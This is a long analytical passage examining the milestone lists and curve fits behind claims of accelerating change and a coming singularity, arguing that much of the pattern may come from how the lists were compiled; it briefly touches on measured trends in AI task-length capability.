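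It is not evidence against a law with a later date. If *q* is 0.5 and *t*∗ is forty years in the future, the expected gap after a milestone one million years ago is 500,020 years, compared with 500,000 if *t*∗ is now. After a milestone 100 years ago, it is 70 years instead of 50, and after one today it is 20 years. The estimate of *t*∗ therefore depends on the few milestones from the last century or two, and the billions of years of earlier ones add almost nothing. Under Kurzweil's reply, the chart does not predict an invention every week, but it also cannot support 2045 or any other date.

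Kelly's criticism holds for exponential growth, and Kurzweil conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". But he replied that the level still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but a doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed society. This is a good reason to watch for thresholds in computing power, but the milestone chart does not measure computing power.

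If milestones follow a hyperbola, though, Kelly is wrong to say that the singularity is always near. An observer in year 1,500 of the example above would see gaps of 1,000 and 500 years and calculate that the remaining gaps add up to 500 years, which puts the singularity in year 2,000. An observer in year 1,875 would get the same answer. A date that stays the same as new milestones arrive would be evidence of a real law, because a date that was an artefact of list-making would move with the observer. The date has moved in hyperbolic fits to world population. Bellina and colleagues note that data up to Charlemagne's time would have put it 300 years ahead, while data up to Napoleon's time would have put it only 30 years ahead.

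Kurzweil proposed plotting the gaps on a logarithmic axis against calendar years, because one can validly extend a straight line on such a chart. A straight line would mean that the gap halves every fixed number of years. But the gaps on the Countdown chart fall from two billion years to fourteen, which is about 27 halvings in four billion years, or one every 150 million years. At that pace, gaps would have stayed at about fourteen years throughout human history. Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, which is too fast, because a fourteen-year gap in the 1970s would then imply one of more than 14,000 years in the 1870s. The chart he offered as a model avoids this problem only because it shows how long inventions such as the telephone took to spread, rather than the gaps between paradigm shifts.

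### Why early logistic growth looks exponential

Far below its ceiling, a logistic curve is almost identical to the exponential *M*e<sup>*a*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>. Dividing this exponential by the logistic formula gives 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. The exponential is therefore 1 per cent higher when *p* is 1 per cent, 11 per cent higher at 10 per cent, and twice as high at the midpoint.

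Modis considers a 15 per cent difference between the exponential and logistic curves, which occurs at 13 per cent of the ceiling, large enough to tell them apart. That may be true for good annual statistics, but the dates for writing in his milestone sources differ by a factor of eight. He also argues that a quantity whose growth still looks exponential but already seriously affects society will increase by a factor of about 7 to 14 before it stops growing. The lower figure follows from the curves, but the upper one rests on a rule of thumb that nothing affects society much until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size.

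Exponential and logistic growth can look alike for a long time. Modis found that an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, and that the curves separated only after cumulative production had reached about 20 per cent of the estimated ceiling. Even a clear midpoint may not be final. Annual output peaked in 1970, but shale drilling later pushed it above that level.

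The exponential and logistic curves fitted to the milestones give very different predictions beyond the data. Modis's exponential predicts that the next three gaps will be 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, while his logistic predicts 38, 45 and 69. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also treats his data as either the first half of a logistic curve or an approach to a singularity. Modis prefers the logistic, but he has changed his estimate of when the slowdown begins. In 2002 he put the fastest change at around 1990. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he used a list of milestones running from fire to artificial intelligence and wrote that the slowdown may begin soon.

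Researchers have had the same argument about AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this length grows exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for fifteen leading models and found a midpoint in June 2025, but acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either curve. METR's chart, extended to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows an exponential rise, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). This is evidence against a midpoint in June 2025, but a logistic curve could still have a later one.

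Ge and colleagues also examined what happens when several technologies, each following an S-curve, multiply one another's effects. This resembles Kurzweil's idea that new paradigms keep exponential growth going as old ones level off. They proved that if the midpoints of the S-curves are evenly spaced, the combined growth is exponential at first, slows as each technology passes its midpoint, and stops after the last one does. Exponential growth can continue only if new technologies keep arriving, and the earlier part of the curve does not show whether they will.

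## The milestone lists and the curves fitted to them

The exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves fitted to the whole history of life are based mainly on two lists of milestones. Modis published one in 2002, and Panov presented the other in Moscow in 2003. Neither knew of the other's work. In 2018 Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to both lists.

### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

Modis began with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with his colleagues. A logistic curve described them, but critics objected that the choice of milestones could be biased, so he gathered twelve lists from other sources. He took 47 events from Sagan's cosmic calendar, 16 from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and 20 from the American Museum of Natural History. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, wrote a list when asked which 25 milestones were the most significant. Three of the lists deal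 only with humans and other primates.

Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself, partly because the others had almost nothing on the twentieth century. Only Sagan's covered it, with a single entry for everything after the Renaissance. Modis supplied almost all the dates for the last hundred years: modern physics (100 years ago), DNA and the transistor (50) and the internet (5). He also assigned exact dates to the events on Sagan's, Boyer's and the museum's lists. He counted 302 dates in all, but the lists in his appendix contain 283 dated entries.

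He turned these dates into one series in four steps:

1. He plotted the dates on ordinary time axes and tried time buckets of several widths.
2. He settled on buckets that widen logarithmically into the past, so that each caught one cluster of dates, a choice that itself favours even spacing on a logarithmic scale.
3. He took the peak of each cluster as the date of a canonical milestone, which gave 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet.
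4. He used the spread of the dates around each peak as its margin of error. Peaks with a single date, such as those of the last hundred years, had no spread, so he gave them the average error, a choice he calls arbitrary.

He got the idea that one law had operated since the Big Bang when he first looked at an early collection of milestones. The 28 canonical milestones cover the same history, so they are not an independent test of it.

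### What the formula measures

Modis wanted to know how fast complexity had grown, but he found no satisfactory definition of complexity and no practical way to measure it. He therefore worked it out from the milestones with a formula of his own:

importance = complexity × duration

Complexity here is the amount that a milestone adds, and duration is the time until the next milestone. He reasoned that an event is more important if it adds more complexity, or if the world then stays unchanged for longer. He argued that a list of only the greatest events will contain events of similar importance, so he treated all the canonical milestones as equally important. The complexity that each one adds is then a constant divided by the time until the next.

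The canonical dates put two billion years between the origin of life and the first cells with nuclei, but only fifty years between modern physics and the transistor. The formula therefore gives the odd result that modern physics, together with the radio, the car and the aeroplane, added 40 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. The calculation uses only the gaps between dates, so a curve fitted to this "complexity" is fitted to those gaps.

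The total also depends on how finely a list divides a period. Two gaps of 50 years contribute 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04 units of complexity, while four gaps of 25 years contribute 4/25 = 0.16 units over the same century, so doubling the number of milestones quadruples the complexity. Modis corrected for this by rescaling the lists so that they all had the same total for the same period. This makes the lists comparable, but it cannot remove the effect of a list dividing recent history more finely than ancient history.

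### Why neither of Modis's curves fails

Modis numbered the canonical milestones from 1 to 28 and fitted two curves to the complexity of the first 27, since the last has no gap after it yet. The exponential is:

ln(complexity) = 0.7554*n* − 23.749

Here *n* is the number of the milestone and ln is the natural logarithm. Complexity grows by a factor of e<sup>0.7554</sup>, or 2.13, from each milestone to the next, so each gap is about 0.47 (1/2.13) times as long as the one before.

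This ratio is an average. In the version of the list that Korotayev reproduces, which starts with the Milky Way and has 26 gaps, the ratio of each gap to the one before it ranges from 0.14 to 1.19. Every gap is shorter than the one before it except the 84 million years after the first flowering plants, which follow a gap of 71 million years.

For the second curve, Modis used the slope of a logistic, because the complexity added per milestone is a rate of growth. He expected complexity to grow logistically because he thought it leads to more complexity, but only up to a limit. He argued that a system with too many connections adapts badly.

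| | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Growth constant per milestone | 0.7554 | 0.7735 |
| Midpoint | None | Milestone 27.89, or about 1990 |
| χ² | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Degrees of freedom | 25 | 24 |
| Confidence level | 30% | 70% |

The statistic χ² (chi-squared) adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve, with each distance measured in units of the data point's error. The degrees of freedom are the number of data points minus the number of constants in the curve. If a curve is right and the errors are realistic, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom, as it is for both curves.

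The confidence levels measure goodness of fit, not the chance that each curve is correct. If the exponential were correct, random errors would produce a fit at least this bad 30 per cent of the time. For the logistic, the figure is 70 per cent, and the two add up to 100 only by coincidence. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when this figure falls below 5 per cent, so they would reject neither curve here.

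A direct comparison favours the logistic more strongly. Its extra constant lowers χ² by 8.1, and if the exponential were correct, an improvement that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. But this calculation relies on the margins of error, and Modis had to make up the margins for the most recent milestones, which is where the curves separate. His fitted constants imply these gaps, in years:

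| Gap after | Canonical dates | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance and printing | 314 | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial Revolution | 125 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| DNA and the transistor | 45 | 29 | 42 |

The exponential fits better after the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, and the two curves fit about equally well after modern physics. The sign of a recent slowdown is the last gap, from 1950 to 1995, and both dates come from Modis's own list. Counting the 1971 microprocessor as equally important would split that gap into intervals of 21 and 24 years.

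Modis warned that χ² leaves out some sources of error, such as large disagreements about an event's date and milestones of unequal importance. As a check, he fitted a logistic to Coren's thirteen transitions and found a midpoint around 1860. He considered this exceptionally good agreement with 1990 for such a coarse list, but conceded it was partly luck. Coren has no transition between printing and digital computers, so his list can hardly show when the rate of change peaked in those five centuries.

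### Long stretches without acceleration

Modis also thought the acceleration had come in seven bursts. In each burst the milestones crowded together, and between bursts they were roughly evenly spaced. He drew a small S-curve for each burst by eye, because each had too few milestones for a proper fit.

From about 800 million to 20 million years ago, he wrote, events such as the first land plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and flowering plants came at comparable intervals. The gaps in the *Britannica* list support this. From the first land plants to the extinction of the dinosaurs, they are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years, with no tendency to shrink.

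Over the same period, the gaps between the canonical milestones fall from 570 million years, after the first multicellular life, to 12 million, after the first hominids. The finer lists instead suggest that evolution kept a fairly steady pace for hundreds of millions of years. They differ because the canonical list merges everything from the Cambrian explosion to the first reptiles but gives early hominids and orangutans a milestone each.

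### Panov's biospheric revolutions

Panov listed nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. He added the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 to mark the end of the last gap. Of his 30 references, 27 were Russian works or Russian translations, and Korotayev found no source that both Panov and Modis had used.

The table shows the part of the two lists where Korotayev considers the match weakest. Where Panov gave a range of dates, the table uses the midpoint, as Korotayev did in his calculations.

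| Canonical milestone | Years ago | Biospheric revolution | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | Reptiles dominate the land | 235 million |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | – | – |
| First primates, asteroid impact | 54.6 million | Dinosaurs die out, mammals dominate | 66 million |
| First hominids | 28.5 million | Many new kinds of ape | 22.5 million |
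| First orangutan | 16.5 million | – | – |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | Hominids separate from other apes | 4.4 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | First stone tools | 1.8 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 650,000 |
| Control of fire | 325,000 | Standardised stone tools | 400,000 |
| Human DNA types diverge | 200,000 | – | – |

From agriculture onwards, the lists nearly match. Both include the first cities and writing, the age of Buddha and the Greek philosophers, the fall of Rome, the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s. The only exception is the modern physics of about 1900, which is missing from Panov's list.

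Panov found that each phase of evolution was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. He expressed this as:

*t*<sub>*n*</sub> = *t*∗ − *T*/*α*<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *t*<sub>*n*</sub> is the date of revolution number *n*, *T* is the four billion years since life began, *α* is 2.67 and *t*∗ is the singularity date, which he calculated as 2004. As on the canonical list, one gap breaks the pattern. The middle dates give 250,000 years between fire and standardised stone tools, but 275,000 between those tools and the Neanderthal culture that follows.

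The formula can also be extended back before the origin of life. The first gap on the list is 2.5 billion years, so the phase before it should have lasted 2.67 times as long, or nearly 7 billion years. From this, Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, estimated that the chemical evolution that led to life took 5 to 7 billion years. But the Earth was only about half a billion years old when life appeared on his list, so he suggested that the chemistry had developed across the Galaxy and that its products had spread between the stars. A simpler explanation is that the law does not hold for the time before life began.

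### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev had doubted both lists, and complained about their choice of events and their dates, until he fitted the same formula to each. He searched for the constants that brought this formula closest to the rates, in milestones per year:

rate = *C*/(*t*∗ − *t*)<sup>*β*</sup>

With an exponent *β* of exactly 1, this is a simple hyperbola.

| | Canonical milestones | Biospheric revolutions |
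|---|---|---|
| *C* | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent *β* | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Singularity date *t*∗ | 2029 | 2027 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

Because both exponents are close to 1, he simplified the formula for the canonical milestones to 2.054/(2029 − *t*). The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829, two hundred years before the singularity date, and about one per thousand years in the year 29, two thousand years before it.

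Even with an R² of 0.9989, a curve fitted to these milestones can be far off on individual gaps. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve reproduces, from 0 to 1. The fit uses the logarithms of the rates, and the highest rate on the canonical list is more than 100 million times the lowest, so even large errors are small compared with the total variation. After the first mammals, for example, the simplified formula gives a gap of 102 million years, while the list has 71 million. After the first stone tools, it gives 1.07 million years, while the list has 1.65 million.

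R² is also a poor guide to the singularity date. Refitting the canonical milestones with the date fixed at 2045 lowers R² only from 0.9989 to about 0.9988. The date also depends on the method, since Panov and Korotayev used almost the same data but calculated dates 23 years apart.

A different choice of events moves the date further. *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, by Panov, LePoire and colleagues, describes a list that covers only changes in technology over the past 40,000 years. A hyperbola fits this list with an R² of 0.99, but its singularity falls in the early twenty-second century.

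### A turn to slower change

Korotayev reads the singularity date as a turning point and thinks the long slowdown he expects has probably already begun. His main reason is that world population grew along a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s and then stopped following it, decades before that curve's singularity date.

This is an argument by analogy, because his fits to the milestones show no clear slowdown. The last gap on each list begins in 1950. It is 45 years on the canonical list, where the simplified formula gives 38, and 41 years on Panov's list, where the formula also gives 41. Any evidence that the turn has come would therefore have to come from outside the milestone lists.

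Panov also began studying a slowdown in science and technology after he had calculated his singularity date. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains his view that the rate cannot become infinite because resources are limited and evolution needs time to test new technologies and cultures. Panov and colleagues likewise conclude that evolution must change its mode as it nears the singularity date, and they ask whether a decelerating phase will follow. These limits make an infinite rate impossible, but they do not show when the slowdown should start, which could be well before or well after the calculated date.

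### Cosmic evolution slowed down

Panov and colleagues divide the history of the universe into two "arms", a cosmic one in which change slowed down after the Big Bang, and a second one, of life and civilisation, in which it sped up. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), Korotayev applied his method to the cosmic arm. He listed thirteen transitions, including the formation of protons and neutrons, atomic nuclei, atoms and the first stars. Eight took place in the first seventeen minutes. Atoms had finished forming after about 370,000 years, and the first stars appeared after 150 million years.

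The best fit was a rate of 0.549 divided by the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. The paper concedes that this "seems too good" and attributes it to the way the rate is defined. For a phase that runs from time *a* to time *b*, Korotayev plots a rate of 1/(*b* − *a*) at the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2. If *b* is thousands of times larger than *a*, then *a* is negligible. The rate is about 1/*b* and the midpoint about *b*/2, so the rate is about 0.5 divided by the midpoint. Any list with such widely spaced dates would produce nearly the same curve, whatever the events on it.

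The paper also tests whether each transition came later than the last by a constant factor. For ten events, the best-fitting factor is about 40 million, with an R² of 0.97. However, the series is far from regular, because the actual factors in Korotayev's table range from about 7 to 10<sup>20</sup>.

The slowdown does not depend on either fit. Korotayev attributes it to the cooling of the universe, which was extremely fast at first and then slower and slower. Quarks could combine into protons, and protons and electrons into atoms, only once the temperature had dropped far enough. This physics is well established, so the history of the universe as a whole has not been one long acceleration. If the speeding up is real, it can only have begun with life on Earth.

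It also undermines Modis's hypothesis that a single law has held since the Big Bang. His list combines the Big Bang, quarks, protons, neutrons and atoms into one milestone. If he had listed them separately, the first gaps between milestones would have been fractions of a second, and his formula would have assigned far more complexity to the earliest milestones than to any human invention.

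## Whether the curve comes from history or from how lists are made

Kurzweil, Modis, Panov and Korotayev all found nearly straight lines when they plotted milestones on logarithmic axes. The lines may reflect the pace of history. They may also appear because people who list great events choose many from the recent past and few from the distant past. A calculation with random dates shows how much of the pattern this selection can explain.

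### Time plotted against time

A milestone's age and the wait that followed it can vary separately, so the Countdown chart is not a tautology merely because both of its axes measure time, though some critics call it one for that reason. If a milestone had occurred every 40 million years, every wait would be the same and the points would form a horizontal line.

Parts of Sagan's list are almost evenly spaced. From 570 to 210 million years ago, its entries are exactly 40 million years apart, and from 4,800 to 500 years ago they are 400 or 500 years apart. Modis suspected that the cosmic calendar's format was responsible. Sagan compressed 15 billion years into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. In these stretches he seems to have listed one event for each day or each second. The chart can therefore show a steady pace, although here that pace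 comes from the calendar.

A logarithmic timeline produces acceleration in the same way. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) describes a hypothetical author who wants to cover billions of years and still include events that matter to readers today, so the author spaces the events evenly along a logarithmic timeline. The post shows that each gap is then a fixed share of the older event's age, which gives a straight line with a slope of 1 on Kurzweil's chart. The line is the same whether the events occurred at these intervals or the author picked them that way.

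### How straight a line random dates give

Nobody spreads events perfectly evenly. A more realistic null model scatters the milestones at random, but log-uniformly, so that a date between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. The canonical list that Korotayev used has 27 milestones, from 10 billion to 5 years ago, and therefore 26 gaps. Random dates over the same range would give roughly the following R²:

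1. If a milestone is *t* years old and the next is *xt* years old, the gap between them is (1 − *x*)*t*. In natural logarithms, ln(gap) = ln(*t*) + ln(1 − *x*).
2. The first term on the right gives a perfectly straight line. The ages vary so widely that the variance of ln(*t*), its average squared distance from the mean, is about 32.
3. The second term is the scatter around the line. With 26 random gaps in this range, the variance of ln(1 − *x*) is about 1.1.
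4. R² is the line's share of the total variance, or 32/(32 + 1.1), which is about 0.97.

Most random lists would have an R² between about 0.95 and 0.985. A typical gap would be off the line by a factor of nearly three, but this hardly lowers R² when the ages differ by factors of up to a billion.

Boyer's list shows how easily a list can score well on this measure. With the dates that Modis assigned, it has thirteen events between 1 and 10 billion years ago, but none between early plants with stems and leaves, 400 million years ago, and the first humans, 2.6 million years ago. Although the dates are far from evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the list's gaps and ages still has an R² of 0.96.

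In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) criticised Kurzweil for printing R² on his exponential fits as if it guaranteed their quality. Modis was also cautious about his own curves, writing that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

### Why the published fits are tighter

Korotayev obtained an R² of 0.9989 for the canonical milestones, much higher than random dates would give. The milestones are too evenly spaced to be random. Each is at least 1.5 times as old as the next, whereas 27 random dates would include about ten neighbouring pairs with a smaller ratio. The chance that random dates would include no such pair is less than 1 in 100,000.

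Modis's buckets can explain this regularity. The buckets widen logarithmically into the past, and he took one milestone from each, so two milestones could seldom be close together on a logarithmic scale. The table shows the same calculation as above for 27 buckets of equal logarithmic width.

| How the milestones are placed | Typical distance of a gap from the line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| At random, log-uniformly | Factor of 2.8 | 0.97 |
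| One at random in each bucket | Factor of 1.5 | 0.995 |
| One at random in the middle half of each bucket | Factor of 1.15 | 0.9994 |
| Canonical milestones | Factor of 1.2 | 0.9989 |

The canonical milestones fall between the two bucket models. The buckets alone can explain why the milestones fit a line better than random dates do.

The dates that went into the buckets were spread much less evenly. The next table counts the dates in Modis's appendix by powers of ten, putting any date on a boundary in the older row. It leaves out the 14 dates from 10 billion or more years ago and the 4 from the last ten years.

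| Years ago | All thirteen lists | Sagan | Boyer | Modis's own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 billion | 69 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 100 million–1 billion | 62 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| 10–100 million | 24 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1–10 million | 50 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 100,000–1 million | 19 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 17 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 100–1,000 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10–100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

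If the dates were log-uniform, every row would have about the same number, but the combined lists have far more dates in the two oldest rows than in any of the five most recent. The bulge between 1 and 10 million years ago comes mostly from the three lists about humans and other primates, which supply 32 of its 50 dates. Of the three lists shown separately, only Modis's own is close to log-uniform, and he compiled it after reading the other twelve.

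The combined dates do become denser towards the present. The top row has 69 dates in nine billion years, while the row from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago has 17 in nine thousand years, about 250,000 times as many per year. But the gaps shrink by a constant factor only after the dates are bucketed.

### Panov's list

Panov used no buckets, yet his revolutions are almost as regular. With the dates that Korotayev used, each revolution is at least 1.6 times as old as the next. If the dates were random, about seven of the nineteen neighbouring pairs would have a smaller ratio than that.

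One possible reason is that Panov took most of his revolutions from the standard divisions of geology and archaeology, using finer divisions closer to the present. Three early revolutions mark the start of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras. The next two mark the start of the Neogene and the Quaternary, which are periods within the Cenozoic. Later revolutions correspond to stone-tool cultures, such as the Acheulean and the Mousterian, and the last ones to the usual ages of history textbooks. Geologists also divide the Palaeozoic into periods, but Panov did not list any period after the first as a separate revolution.

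This is a reasonable way to tell the story of human origins, because the spread of apes matters more to it than the start of the Devonian. It also keeps the number of entries per power of ten roughly constant, regardless of the pace of evolution.

The even spacing also depends on an unusual date. Panov put the start of the Quaternary at 4.4 million years ago, but geologists now put it at about 2.6 million. With the later date, the start of the Quaternary would be only 1.4 times as old as his next revolution, the first stone tools.

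Panov's series may still reflect history, because geologists placed many of their boundaries at real upheavals, such as mass extinctions. But his list cannot show that the upheavals came faster and faster, because he selected only some of the boundaries.

### Memory and missing evidence

In 2006, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up his own accelerating list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* and then questioned it. He placed one turning point 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, the next 256 lifetimes before, the next 128, and so on. The series runs from the spread of modern humans out of Africa, through agriculture, writing and ancient Greece, to the personal computer.

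He allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 per cent, but many entries combine events that are further apart than that. The entry for 1400, eight lifetimes before 2040, includes the Mongol Empire, Chinese voyages of exploration, guns, the Renaissance, European printing and the Reformation. The Reformation began in 1517, 523 years before 2040 rather than 640, an error of 18 per cent. With so many events to choose from, an author can find something important near almost any date.

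Schmidhuber advised readers to treat the list with some skepticism. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see history converge in his own lifetime, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him and ignored others. He also suggested that such lists may reflect how people divide their memory of the past. A society's history books might give the period between two and four lifetimes ago about as much space as the period between four and eight, although the second period is twice as long.

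Memory of this kind would produce a log-uniform list even if history moved at a constant pace. Suppose that important events occur at a steady rate and that the chance of remembering one is proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is its age. The number remembered per year is then *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant. Adding this up between ages *a* and *b* gives:

∫<sub>*a*</sub><sup>*b*</sup> (*k*/*t*) d*t* = *k* ln(*b*/*a*)

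The result depends only on the ratio *b*/*a*, so every power of ten contributes the same number of events.

In 2019 Cristian Candia and colleagues measured attention to scientific papers, patents, songs, films and biographies, and found that it falls quickly at first and then slowly. They attributed the fast decline to people no longer talking about a work, and the slow one to the survival of written records. This supports the idea of a bias towards recent events. But their curve is a sum of two exponentials, not 1/*t*, and covers decades rather than thousands of years, so Schmidhuber's rule for the longer past remains a conjecture.

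The loss of evidence can explain a shortage of events from before there were people, which human memory cannot. Erosion and heat destroy old rocks, soft bodies rarely become fossils, and most wood, cloth and leather rots. Less evidence therefore survives from the distant past, and the oldest surviving example of something may be much younger than the first one.

One of the sources for Kurzweil's chart is an example of this. *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, his list of references for the chart, cites a 2004 paper on a Stone Age hut in Israel, about 23,000 years old, that contained what was then the oldest known bedding. Archaeologists have since found grass bedding about 200,000 years old in a South African cave. Most of the other references also give evidence for the date of a particular event. They can support the dates on the chart, but they provide no rule for choosing which events to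 include.

### The same method with other events

Applying the method to something that nobody expects to reach a singularity can expose a selection effect. The biologist P. Z. Myers, quoted in the blog post *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), did this with cows. Kurzweil's milestones include mammals, primates and humans, and Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions.

By rough modern estimates, mammals appeared about 200 million years ago, even-toed hoofed mammals 55 million, the cattle and antelope family 20 million, the wild aurochs 2 million years ago, and domestic cattle 10,500 years ago. The gaps between these dates, about 145, 35, 18 and 2 million years, shrink at every step because each group belongs to the one before it and the last group is recent.

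Only the human line led to computers, as Kurzweil could reply, but this means he chose the biological milestones by looking back from the result. A list of any living species' ancestors would make its recent branches similarly prominent.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted his curve. As a counterexample, he said a pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and conclude that space travel was winding down. Lanier thought this forecast was poor but used essentially the same reasoning as Kurzweil's.

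Lanier also described an accelerating series that had already ended. American independence, the Civil War, votes for women and the civil rights movement came at shorter and shorter intervals, followed closely by campaigns against war and for the rights of women, gay people and animals. The series, if extended, pointed to a singularity in about 1969. Lanier was nine that year, and he remembered a giddy sense of accelerating change and then widespread disappointment.

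He believed that moral progress was real and that the series had shown something true about the 1960s, but he objected to projecting it forward. Because he picked the events decades later to make a point, they can't be used to estimate how often such projections fail.

### A similar pattern in evolutionary rates

Biologists have long argued about the rate of evolution, which also seems to rise towards the present. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich reported that evolution appears faster when biologists measure it over shorter intervals. Animals introduced to an island a century ago may seem to change thousands of times faster than lineages in the fossil record.

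The following year Stephen Jay Gould called this a psychological and mathematical artefact. Researchers seldom bother to measure animals that have hardly changed in a short time, and seldom compare fossils that have changed beyond recognition over a long time, so most of the changes they measure are of moderate size. Dividing changes of similar size by shorter intervals gives higher rates, even if evolution has not sped up.

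Measurement errors have the same effect. Suppose two samples of a species differ by one millimetre in average tooth length by chance. If they are ten years apart, the apparent rate is 0.1 millimetres a year. If they are a million years apart, it is a millionth of a millimetre a year. Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu showed in 2024 that such noise produces a hyperbola when researchers plot the rate against the interval. When they randomly reassigned the amounts of change to different intervals, they got much the same curve as with the real data.

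Modis's formula for complexity has a similar weakness, because all its variation comes from the gaps between events. If authors accept less important events when they reach recent history, their lower standard shortens the gaps, and the formula then gives faster growth in complexity.

However, a lower standard for recent events may explain only part of the acceleration. For it to explain all of it, importance per year would have to be constant across the canonical list, which would make modern physics 40 million times less important than the origin of life. Some biologists might accept that ratio, and nobody has a scale for checking it.

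### What independent lists can prove

Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by saying that fifteen independent lists showed the same trend. Modis, who had collected the data, disputed that count. Kurzweil had taken fourteen lists from Modis's articles and added the canonical milestones as the fifteenth, but these were an average of thirteen of those fourteen. Two of the fourteen were not independent either. Modis's own list and Boyer's, for which Modis had supplied the dates, both drew heavily on the other twelve.

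That leaves twelve lists of uneven quality. One came from a biology professor's class assignment. Only Sagan's gave dates for the whole period from the Big Bang to the present, while the others covered the parts that interested their authors. Twelve lists are still enough to show that the crowding of events towards the present doesn't come from a single author.

Korotayev had a better argument, because Modis and Panov used no common source. To keep their sources separate, he took Panov's dates from a Russian article instead of the later English version, which cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, one of Modis's sources. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Even so, the two fitted hyperbolas have almost the same exponent, constant and singularity date. Korotayev was most impressed that both exponents were so close to 1.

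But the null model predicts an exponent of 1. Whatever events a log-uniform list contains, its gaps are proportional to age, so the number of milestones per year is proportional to 1/age.

The constant *C* depends on how many milestones an author includes. Modis has about 2.8 gaps per power of ten and Panov about 2.2, so their constants are similar. If each milestone is half as far from the singularity date as the one before, *C* is 2. Leaving out every second milestone lowers it to 1.33, though the history is the same. Modis was looking for roughly the 25 most significant events, and a different target would have changed the constant.

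The singularity dates are also close because both lists end with a gap from 1950 to the 1990s, and the length of that gap largely determines when the series should end. Modis and Panov both thought that something important had happened in the 1990s, then the most recent decade, but they chose different events. Modis, in Geneva, listed the internet and the human genome, while Panov, in Moscow, listed the collapse of the communist bloc.

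Sources that didn't copy from each other can still share a bias. Schmidhuber made this point about Kurzweil's historians, who were all his contemporaries and might all have overrated their own times. Modis and Panov compiled their lists within a few years of each other, so they could share such a bias too. Their agreement would be strong evidence for a law of history only if they would have produced different curves without such a law.

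### A test with old lists

Lists from centuries ago could distinguish between the two explanations. Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who looked back on European printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. The second gap was half as long as the first, so the historian could have predicted that history would converge in about 1540.

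Only a real law would keep the singularity date the same from one author to the next. The two explanations also predict different numbers of recent milestones. The table uses Korotayev's curve for the canonical list, which places each milestone about 0.51 times as far from 2029 as the one before. The last column assumes that every author treats the recent past as Modis did in 2000.

| Year in which the author writes | Milestones in the previous century under a law ending in 2029 | Milestones in the previous century if the pattern comes from list-making |
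|---|---|---|
| 1525 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 1825 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1925 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A list from 2000 cannot distinguish between the explanations, but their predictions for a list from 1525 differ by a factor of about eight. Researchers could test them with a few dozen old chronicles and textbooks if they decided in advance which books to use and how to identify the main events in each. They would also have to compare lists of similar length, because a chronicle with hundreds of entries will include many minor events from its author's lifetime.

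The result would probably lie between the two columns. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* proposes a bias towards the present but also suggests that population growth was the main cause of the acceleration in historical times, since more people make more discoveries. Old lists would help measure the bias. If authors in 1825 regularly named two milestones from the previous century and later authors kept only one of them, a modern list probably has about twice as many recent milestones as it should.

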